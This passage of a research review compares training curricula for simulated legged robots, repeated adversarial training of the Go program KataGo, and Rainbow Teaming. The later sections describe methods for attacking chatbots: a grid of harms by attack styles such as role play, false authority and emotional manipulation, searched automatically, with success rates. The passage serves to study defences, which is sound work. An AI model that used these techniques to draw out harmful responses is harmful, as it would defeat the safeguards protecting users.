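Gilewicz and colleagues tested the trained robots on random levels at three difficulties and on seven kinds of held-out terrain, such as plain staircases. For each robot and test, the top group is the curriculum with the best average and all those not significantly below it, which gives 20 top groups. The table shows the success rates of eight curricula, first on random levels at d = 0.25 and then on held-out terrain.

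| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
| Easy random | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
| Mixed random | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 |
| Terrain curriculum | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |
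| Robust PLR | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
| SFL | 86.3 / 55.9 | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 |

The terrain curriculum is in 13 of the 20 top groups, and ACCEL is in 11. Uniform random training is in none, even when the test uses the same full-difficulty levels as its training. A version of PAIRED in which the two agents imitate each other leads every test on Spot but almost never succeeds on Go2.

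On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the curriculum that scores highest on random levels at d = 0.25 does not score highest on held-out terrain. On each robot, one of the two leads is too small to be significant, so this is modest evidence that the ranking depends on the test. Some pairs of curricula give clearer evidence. For example, easy random training and the terrain curriculum score almost the same on random levels on Go1 (61.6% and 62.3%), but 38.6% and 45.8% on held-out terrain.

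### How much credit belongs to adaptive selection

On Go1's random levels, the best curriculum is a version of ACCEL that scores levels by learning progress, the change in the robot's return since its last visit to that level. It solves 64.0% of them, compared with 34.9% for uniform random training. Easy random training, one of the easy-start controls, gets about 27 of those 29 points without measuring weakness, so most of the difference can't be credited to choosing levels well.

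Easy levels help because a robot that falls over on every level has little to learn from. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) describes a similar problem in training a simulated robot to walk at different speeds. Uniform sampling and a curriculum that favoured the tasks with the lowest reward both kept assigning speeds at which the robot always failed, so neither gave it much useful practice.

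How much a curriculum helps also depends on the level space. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the terrain ranges to suit W01-TEK, where uniform random training finishes less than 7 points behind the best curriculum on the random levels at d = 0.25. At full difficulty, the best curriculum solves 43.5% of random levels on W01-TEK, 19.1% on Go1 and at most 5% on each of the other three robots. Uniform random training may therefore have done poorly on the four robots other than W01-TEK partly because the ranges were too hard for them, and narrower ranges might have closed part of the gap without any curriculum.

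Adaptive methods still helped on held-out terrain. Mixed random training is a fair comparison for ACCEL because it also covers a range of difficulties. ACCEL beat it by 2.6 points on Go1, 6.0 on Go2, 4.1 on Barkour and 5.3 on Spot, but trailed it by 1.0 point on W01-TEK. Some of ACCEL's gain may come from editing levels rather than choosing them. The terrain curriculum beat mixed random training by 3.3 points on Go1 and 8.6 on Barkour, but by less than half a point on the other robots.

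SFL and uniform random training draw from the same full-difficulty levels, and SFL did better on held-out terrain for all five robots, scoring 45.2% against 22.3% on Barkour. The comparison does not fully separate the effect of selecting levels from the effect of starting on easy ones, because SFL also shifts training towards easier levels by skipping those the robot never solves.

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found both broad practice and targeting useful for training a simulated two-legged walker. Choosing levels at random in the first phase widened the range covered, and a second phase focused on levels with more left to learn made training more efficient.

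### Why similar scores on random levels can mislead

Easy random training and the terrain curriculum tie on Go1's random levels partly because neither could score much higher. The robot follows commands that include turning, so even a perfect walker on flat ground would finish far enough from the start in only about 70% of cases. The two curricula differ on random levels at full difficulty, where easy random training solves 13.2% and the terrain curriculum solves 19.1%. The 7-point gap on held-out terrain may therefore be due as much to the terrain's difficulty as to its novelty.

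Another part of the explanation is probably gaps. Gilewicz and colleagues also measured the widest gap that each robot could cross at least half the time on otherwise flat ground. On Go1, ranking the curricula by this width gives almost the same order as ranking them by success on random levels:

| Curriculum on Go1 | Widest gap crossed | Random levels solved | Held-out terrain solved |
|---|---|---|---|
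| ACCEL with learning progress | 2.7 cm | 64.0% | 40.4% |
| Terrain curriculum | 2.1 cm | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Easy random | 2.1 cm | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| ACCEL | 0.8 cm | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| Uniform random | 0 cm | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| PAIRED | 0 cm | 28.9% | 37.3% |

Almost every random level contains gaps, but only one of the seven kinds of held-out terrain does. A robot that can't cross gaps can still do well on stairs and slopes, which would explain why PAIRED nearly matches easy random training on held-out terrain despite solving less than half as many random levels. The same pattern appears on Barkour, where robots trained with SFL cross no gaps and solve only 31.1% of random levels but score highest on held-out terrain. An average over random levels can depend heavily on one skill, even though each level varies in eight ways.

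### How new the held-out terrain is

The held-out terrain consists largely of the same ingredients as the training levels. Each kind comes in four strengths, which makes 28 combinations.

| Held-out terrain | Strengths tested | Strengths beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | 6 and 8 cm |
| Stairs down | 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | None |
| Slope up | 5, 10, 15 and 20° | 20° |
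| Slope down | 5, 10, 15 and 20° | None |
| Trenches | 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm wide | 10, 15 and 20 cm |
| Waves | 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | None |
| Blocks | 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | 8 cm |

In 21 of the 28 combinations, the strength is one that training levels can have, and the terrain is new mainly because each feature appears alone. Some of this terrain could even occur in training, such as a plain staircase with 4 cm steps, although random draws would almost never produce a staircase without adding slopes, bumps, gaps or blocks. Waves and trenches differ somewhat more from the training terrain. The waves are regular, unlike the random bumps in training, and the trenches are shallower and closer together than the training gaps.

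Random levels test new examples of a named category, which is the weakest of the four tests of generalisation. The held-out terrain is in the same class as new attack methods, because it rearranges known features and makes a quarter of them stronger. Neither tests an unnamed category, such as loose sand.

New arrangements of terrain can still be hard for a robot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, trained one robot controller on a hand-designed curriculum with fixed routes and another on routes that an adaptive curriculum chose. When the robot then had to climb platforms from many directions, though none higher than those in training, the first controller succeeded 58.7% of the time and the second 98.4%. Gilewicz and colleagues' benchmark would probably not reveal this weakness, because its stairs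 and slopes surround the starting point in both training and testing, so a robot walking outwards meets them head-on.

### Limits of the comparison

Gilewicz and colleagues ran all the benchmark's training and testing in simulation, so the rankings may not hold on real ground. Rudin and colleagues did move their controllers to a real robot. The rankings also apply to only one learner and one training budget, and on Go1 and Barkour success was still rising when training ended. The curricula might also rank differently for a learner that can see. Liu and colleagues blame the failures of their hand-designed curriculum partly on overfitting to what the robot perceives along fixed routes, and a robot that can't see the ground has less opportunity to overfit in this way.

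Another weakness is that Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Each top group involves 13 comparisons with the leader, so there are 260 in all. Even if all the curricula were equally good, about 13 of these would appear significant at the 5% level, and choosing the highest average as the reference makes false differences even more likely. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes one standard correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons.

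The difference between easy random training and the terrain curriculum on Go1's held-out terrain remains significant after correcting for all 260 comparisons. The finding that uniform random training is in no top group is less secure. On Go2's random levels at d = 0.25, it scores 20.0% and the leader scores 34.1%, but the p-value is only about 0.02 because results vary so much between runs. Correcting for just the 13 comparisons in that setting would lower the significance threshold to about 0.004 and put uniform random training in the top group.

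Large variation between runs can also put a poor curriculum in a top group. On W01-TEK's random levels, the version of PAIRED with mutual imitation is in the top group with an average of 70.3%, while easy random training is excluded despite averaging 90.2%. The PAIRED runs differ so much that the test cannot rule out a tie with the leader, whereas the easy random runs are consistent enough that their small deficit is significant. More runs would help, since the benchmark has five per method and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends at least 20 in a pilot study just to estimate this variation.

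## KataGo: repeated training against attacks at Go

Gilewicz and colleagues tested their walking robots on difficult terrain but did not search for the slope or staircase each robot handled worst. Go allows a harsher test, because researchers can train one program solely to beat another and repeat this each time the other program improves.

Go also favours the defender. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the best programs play far better than people, that an attacker can only make legal moves, and that a program can in principle resist attacks without playing worse. The main attack they studied is simple enough that novices can easily learn to defend against it. If practice on known attacks can ever cover a whole category of attack, it should do so in Go.

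### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when Tseng and colleagues did their research, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search a tree of possible continuations. Each pass through the tree is called a visit and usually ends at a new position. With one visit, KataGo relies on the network's initial output. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), their plain-language summary, reports wins against KataGo at 65,536 visits, about a thousand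 times that threshold.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the first of these attackers. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal weights. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. It is a poor player otherwise, and loses to human amateurs. Its wins follow a pattern called the cyclic attack:

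1. The attacker builds a small group in an area that KataGo is likely to control.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere.
5. The attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays high even many moves after the ring can no longer be saved, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the same trick to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without a computer's help, as the records in *Human games* show.

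### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its training games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He added positions with other kinds of ring as online players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even when KataGo played without search.

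That figure comes from an attacker trained against an older KataGo. When researchers trained attackers against the newer versions, the attackers won again. The table's last column compares the attacker's total training computation, including what it inherited from earlier attackers, with KataGo's.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
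| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The amount of computation used to train an attacker matters because, with enough of it, the attacker could win simply by playing better Go. A copy of KataGo would win half its games against KataGo, so anyone who can repeat the whole training can reach a 50% win rate. Tseng and colleagues therefore define one kind of robustness as the least computation needed to train an attacker that reaches a given win rate while using no more search than the defender. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this amount, since someone may find an attack that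 needs less computation.

The May 2024 results are the clearest example of a repair that did not extend to a new form of the attack. In February 2024, Wu had added positions from the two attackers that beat the December version to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0% in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 cyclic attacker further against the repaired version. This took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 chip), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's own training. The new attacker learned to build bigger, oblong rings, and its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

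It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the attacker trained against that version. The December version was therefore already weak to bigger rings. The earlier search had found a different weakness, and training on that one did not remove the weakness to bigger rings.

### The gift attack

The gift attack exploits the superko rule and needs no ring. Most Go rules include superko, which prevents endless games by forbidding moves that recreate an earlier position. In the attack, KataGo adds a stone to make a pair, and the attacker captures both. KataGo plays as if it could then capture one stone back, but the attacker has arranged the board so that the recapture would break the rule. KataGo therefore gives away two stones for nothing, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

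KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives a marker for moves those rules forbid. But in comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those games.

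The hand-made positions contained only rings, so they did not cover the gift attack. Training on rings left this flaw in place but did not create it, since Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions. The attacker wins much less often when KataGo searches with many visits per move, because the mistake becomes visible within two or three moves.

Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the original attacker, one that had not yet learned to build rings. They wanted variety, and starting every search from a finished cyclic attacker might have produced only more rings.

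### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The first defence might have failed because so little of KataGo's training involved attacks, or because people had to think of the positions. The second defence changed both. Starting from the undefended version of KataGo and the original attacker, Tseng and colleagues repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that attacker stops rising.
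2. Train the attacker further against the improved KataGo, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or runs out of its computing budget.

Repeated training against attacks is a weakness-driven curriculum in which an attacker finds the weaknesses, so no written list is needed. KataGo's training data also included all the games from earlier rounds, which probably helped the model retain its ability to beat the older attackers.

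The training worked against every attacker KataGo had practised against. With a moderate amount of search, the final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to them. Tseng and colleagues then tested it with three attackers it had not faced. One, from the ninth round, had trained against each version of KataGo in turn. The other two had trained against only the final version, as an outsider would have to.

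| Attacker | Starting point | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | Eighth-round attacker | Not listed | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" | Early version of the original attacker | 81% | 4% | Not listed | 5% |
| "Stall" | Original attacker | 91% | 5% | Not listed | 9% |

The atari attacker is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo builds a long ring, then threatens to cut the ring at one point. KataGo could capture some of the stones in atari, but it repairs the cut instead and loses the whole ring on the next move. The stall attacker passes on its first few turns, then builds a different ring.

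KataGo gained some protection when it ran with plenty of search. At 4,096 visits, the two outside attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended version. Training the two outside attackers for longer did not seem to help, as both had stopped improving.

The protection was incomplete even with far more search. The ninth-round attacker never trained against KataGo at more than 512 visits, but it won 42% of games at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues don't treat the atari attacker's 4% win rate as proof that it could never do better, because the original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits.

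Some versions of KataGo from the middle rounds also looked more robust than they were. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions they trained against, but the ninth-round attacker beat every one of those versions, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck refining the first method that partly worked. Training against a weak attacker also helps the defender less, because it exposes few mistakes to correct.

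Training against attacks made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defended version. Go may not require this trade-off between strength and robustness in principle.

### Why KataGo did not learn about rings in general

All the new attacks that Tseng and colleagues describe use rings, except the gift attack. The attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and especially in the shape of the group inside it. The second-round attacker built a very large inner group, while the ninth-round one settled on a small diamond. People see these as variations on one trick, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn to beat each one more or less separately.

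KataGo failed one of the four tests of generalisation, a fresh adaptive search within a named category. Each new attacker produced rings that were rare or absent in the training games, so KataGo's good results against earlier attackers did not carry over.

Wu explains that rings differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in whether they enclose safe space of their own, in whether the inner group can survive, and in how many empty points each group has left. Eight such features with three possibilities each would give 6,561 kinds of ring. The real number is far larger, and different kinds can require different moves.

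Ordinary Go has just as many kinds of fight, but those come up constantly when KataGo plays itself. Rings rarely come up, and what KataGo learns from other fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. An attacker that has found one winning flaw also gains little by finding a second. Wu therefore expects any one attacker to find one or two flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, and miss many others. At that rate, nine rounds could cover only a small part of the category.

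The experiments mostly support the hypothesis that practice teaches a model to handle the attacks it trained on and not a general skill, though they don't rule out some carryover. The cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 version nearly always built the same inner shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that earlier defensive training had left fewer shapes that worked, but an attacker needs only one.

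### Changing the network

Another possible explanation is the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points first and from distant points only after many layers. Wu had suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Other strong programs with the same weakness, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, also used convolutional networks.

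Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The program learned only from games against itself, so it could not copy mistakes from a convolutional program. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

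Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits, although it plays so badly that it should win none. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The extra training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program's entire training. The result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the vulnerability.

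Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the problem lies in self-play training. Playing only against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that the copy also avoids, so both can share a faulty rule that neither exploits. PAIRED's reward similarly misses a weakness that its two agents share. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

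A mixed design has had better results, but in a weaker test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. ResTNet lowered a cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9% and evaluated ring positions more accurately. The paper leaves the design of other attacks to future work. The 23.9% is therefore more comparable to the original attacker's 2.5% against the vision transformer than to the 78% reached after adaptive training, and an attacker trained against ResTNet might do much better.

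### The cost of finding the next attack

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The ratio is still about 15 to 1 without the ninth attacker, which KataGo never trained against. Defending this way therefore uses most of the compute to find new attacks and much less to learn to resist them.

An outsider doesn't have to run nine rounds of training, because an attack needs only one remaining weakness, while the defender has to find and repair them all. The atari attacker took 1,401 GPU-days in all, compared with about 28,300 for the final defended KataGo, including the original program and the attackers used to train it.

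Tseng and colleagues propose reducing the computation needed to find attacks, so that a defender can train against many more of them. One possible method is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the signals inside a network to provoke failures instead of searching for complete attacks. This would help most if the attacks were also more varied, because a defender would learn little more from a thousand attackers that all use the same ring attack than from one of them.

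Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with PSRO, which trains a program against a growing population of strategies, or with DeepNash, which has mastered the board game Stratego and is designed to learn a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Training with either might reveal rings without anyone specifying them in advance. They also propose updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it, so that the attacker has no fixed target. They did not test any of these remedies.

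### Go programs since 2024

*Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions, mentions continuing work to fix blind spots and misjudged positions through 2025. In the summer of 2026, KataGo moved to a transformer design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it gives no results for rings. The experiment with the vision transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem. No published study appears to have trained a new attacker against this design.

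The evidence on how current programs cope is only anecdotal. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by pretending to be stupid. They play chaotic moves and let the program follow until it collapses, which Ke said can work even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. He said people learned the method from weak programs built to beat strong ones, which fits the history of the cyclic attack. The article doesn't identify a version of any program or include a game record, so it doesn't show whether the latest KataGo still has the weakness.

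In 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes as a first. Shin appears to have won through ordinary strong play, without a trick like the cyclic attack.

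## Rainbow Teaming: searching a fixed grid of harms and attack styles

Each attacker trained against KataGo found one or two ways to win and refined them. Searches that reward only success often narrow like this, leaving the defender with a training set full of near-copies. Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods, looks for good solutions of many different kinds. In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues used it to find attacks on chatbots, with a grid defining the kinds of attack.

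### Quality-diversity search

The method needs two functions. The fitness f(x) measures how good a solution x is, and the descriptor d(x) gives its kind. For every kind z, the search looks for the best solution of that kind:

best(z) = the x with the highest f(x) among all x where d(x) = z

Rainbow Teaming builds on MAP-Elites, a simple search algorithm from 2015. MAP-Elites sorts solutions by kind into the cells of a grid, called the archive, and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored solution, alters it slightly, and works out which cell the altered version belongs in. It stores the altered version there if the cell is empty or if the altered version is better than the current solution.

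Each solution is compared only with others in its own cell, so one very strong solution cannot replace those in other cells. A solution from one cell can also be the starting point for another. For example, an attack that gets a model to give advice on fraud may need only small changes to get advice on hacking.

### How Rainbow Teaming works

One side of the grid lists ten kinds of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, discrimination, fraud, cybercrime and terrorism. The other lists ten attack styles: slang, technical terms, role play, false authority, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypothetical questions, historical settings and uncommon dialects. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. After filling the grid with simple starting prompts, the search repeats these steps:

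1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and choose a different cell as the target.
2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt twice, once to fit the new cell's harm and once to fit its style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original's.
4. Send the new prompt to the chatbot under attack.
5. Have another language model, the judge, compare the chatbot's response with its response to the prompt already in the target cell.
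6. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against two other small open models. GPT-4 classified which responses were unsafe. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or when it could alter prompts only within their own cells. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't apply to current chatbots, but the experiments are still useful for comparing ways of testing a defence.

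The judge compares pairs of responses because the search can exploit a fixed scale. When Samvelyan and colleagues instead kept the prompt with the higher score from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, success rose as measured by Llama Guard but fell as measured by GPT-4. This suggests that the search was partly exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes.

### Searching where attacks are weak

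Samvelyan and colleagues bias the choice of target cell towards cells whose current attack is weak. The fitness F of a cell is the probability, according to Llama Guard, that the response to its prompt is unsafe. The chance of choosing a cell is proportional to e^(−F/t), with t set to 0.1. (The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, but the text describes a bias towards low fitness.)

A weakness-driven curriculum has the opposite bias. The table compares the two for three invented cells, treating F as the model's failure rate.

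| Cell | F | Share of the search | Share of training in a weakness-driven curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, role play | 0.9 | 0.1% | 56% |
| Fraud, slang | 0.5 | 4.7% | 31% |
| Fraud, misspellings | 0.2 | 95.2% | 13% |

Rainbow Teaming's search is meant to fill the grid, so it spends little effort on a cell that already has a strong attack. A curriculum spends most of its effort on such cells because it is meant to repair the model.

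Samvelyan and colleagues compare their fitness score with regret, because a chatbot that gives a harmful response could always have refused instead. No prompt in the grid is therefore like a sealed maze, where no better result is possible.

Rainbow Teaming later trained a model on whole archives from the search, with the same number of prompts from every cell. The training set therefore targets weaknesses only in that the search had selected each prompt for its effect on that model. The model doesn't get more practice on the cells where it is weaker.

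### Three tests of the trained model

For the training experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They trained on 12 archives and kept 3 for testing. A larger model, instructed to be safe, wrote a refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts, and the 7B model learned to imitate these refusals. The table gives attack success rates. GPT-4 judged the results for the archives and the fresh search, and Llama Guard judged those for PAIR, a separate attack method.

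| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from the held-out archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| A fresh search of the same grid | 92% | 39% |
| PAIR | 14% | 0% |

The 0.3% figure, or one prompt in 300, is relevant to an attacker who copies a known attack from the internet, while the 39% figure is relevant to one who can keep trying new prompts on the trained model.

Attacks also tend to work best on the model they were found on. In a separate experiment, prompts found on Mistral 7B worked 96% of the time on that model but only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B. Training changes a model, so old attacks can stop working even if similar ones would still succeed.

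The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3%, this reaches 39% after about 165 attempts. The search generates at least 16 prompts per round, so over 2,000 rounds it makes at least 320 attempts per cell on average, and the similarity check discards about a quarter of them. The real attempts are not independent, because the search builds on whatever has worked, but the calculation shows that a model can resist almost every prompt and still have a working attack in many cells.

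Training still brought a large improvement, cutting the success rate of a fresh search from 92% to 39%. Samvelyan and colleagues achieved much of that without any training by placing a standing instruction to be safe before each conversation. With the instruction, the search succeeded in 51% of cells, but the model also refused some harmless questions.

The Rainbow Teaming researchers expected more rounds of search and training to lower the 39% further. Samvelyan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, which includes this work, confirms that they completed only one round. KataGo's results after nine rounds are a reason for caution about that expectation.

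Only the PAIR test used a different attack method. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a request for one specific harmful behaviour until the chatbot complies. Samvelyan and colleagues ran it on JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 such behaviours, and took the drop from 14% to 0% as evidence that the training also protects against attacks unlike those in the archives.

The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because PAIR was not very effective against this model even before training, when it drew 14 harmful responses covering 11 of the 100 behaviours. Rainbow Teaming, aimed at the same list, drew 66 covering 41. The paper does not say whether the researchers ran PAIR again on the trained model or reused its earlier prompts. If they reused the prompts, this was a test of old attacks, like the one with the held-out archives.

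The experiment also has no comparison model trained on ordinary harmful requests paired with refusals, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from searching for the model's weaknesses and how much from 1,200 more examples of refusing.

Training slightly lowered the model's scores on other tests. Its accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on a test of school mathematics and from 41.2% to 40.5% on one of general knowledge, and an automatic rating of its helpfulness also fell. But none of these tests consists of harmless requests written in the ten attack styles, so a model that had learned to refuse all role play could score just as well on them.

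### One trick in many cells

The grid's categories overlap. A role-play prompt can also contain slang, and a request about fraud can also be about cybercrime. The same trick can therefore fill many cells, as Samvelyan and colleagues found when they removed the check that discards close copies:

| Measure | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 92% | 99% |
| Similarity of wording among the prompts (self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
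| Compression ratio | 3.1 | 6.4 |

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the prompts share. The compression ratio measures how much removing repetition shrinks a file of the prompts. Without the check, the attacks succeeded more often but were much more repetitive, because the search reused effective wording across cells. So a full grid of 100 working attacks may represent far fewer than 100 weaknesses.

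Samvelyan and colleagues point out that such repetition can reveal a failure that doesn't depend on the category. This fits the general-skill hypothesis, but they did not test whether fixing such a failure also protects against attacks outside the grid.

The check compares only the wording of each new prompt with that of the prompt it came from, so two cells can still hold the same trick in different words. The cell labels can also be wrong, because the search assumes that the mutator followed its instructions and doesn't classify the finished prompt. Llama Guard later checked the harms, counting an attack as successful only if the response broke the rule for that cell's harm. By that measure, 95% of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded. The experiment included no similar check of the styles.

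### Bigger and fuller grids

Samvelyan and colleagues list two limits of the method: people fix the categories in advance, and the number of cells caps how many prompts one archive can hold. Later work has mostly removed the second limit but kept the first.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. It keeps every prompt that scores above a set level, so it doesn't need to compare prompts in pairs. Against one 8-billion-parameter model, it collected an average of 10,418 prompts per run, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. When only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell was counted, its attack success rate in one set of runs was 96%, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming.

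RainbowPlus selects prompts with a small version of Llama Guard, and the final test used a larger version. If the two make similar mistakes, the success rate is too high, and the earlier experiment with Llama Guard's scores suggests it could be. Both methods produced about equally diverse prompts, but Dang and colleagues measured this on one prompt per cell, so the diversity of the full collection is unknown. They acknowledge that people still have to choose the grid's categories, which makes the method hard to adapt to harms or attacks outside them.

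Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, enlarged the grid to 14 harms and 11 styles, or 154 cells. They trained four attacking models and divided the styles among them, regularly reassigning each style to a model that produced it often. They also had a language model label the style of each finished prompt, which Rainbow Teaming did not do. On the same three target models, their method filled 96% to 98% of the 154 cells, while Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66%. The paper leaves the effect of using other categories to future work.

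Researchers have also adapted the grid to other settings. *T-MAP* (2026) searches a grid of harms and attack styles for attacks on agents that use software tools, and stores the agent's actions alongside each prompt. DACE, which trains an attacker and a defender together, uses a 120-cell grid derived from Rainbow Teaming's.

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the named categories with two scales that measure how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority the user claims. Together the scales form a grid of 625 cells. On Llama-3-8B, the search filled 394 cells (63%), and 370 of them held a prompt whose response scored above 0.5 for harm. On GPT-5-Mini, it filled 72% of the cells, but none held a prompt whose response scored above 0.5.

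The scales are finer than a list of styles, but people still chose them. A request hidden in computer code would have a position on both scales, but nothing in the search encourages trying one. GPT-5-Mini's clean map therefore covers only the prompts the search produced. The highest score on that model was also exactly 0.5 for every attack method tested, so the map is clean only if 0.5 counts as safe.

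### Letting the categories change

Samvelyan's thesis proposes an archive that would add categories when new kinds of attack appear. Some methods from 2026 go in this direction. One is *TreeTeaming*, which attacks models that handle both images and text. It arranges attack strategies in a tree, then prompts a language model with the tree to produce a strategy unlike any already there. The tree can therefore grow during the search, but only with strategies that the language model generates and classifies as new. OMNI-EPIC, the system that writes its own training tasks, has the same limit.

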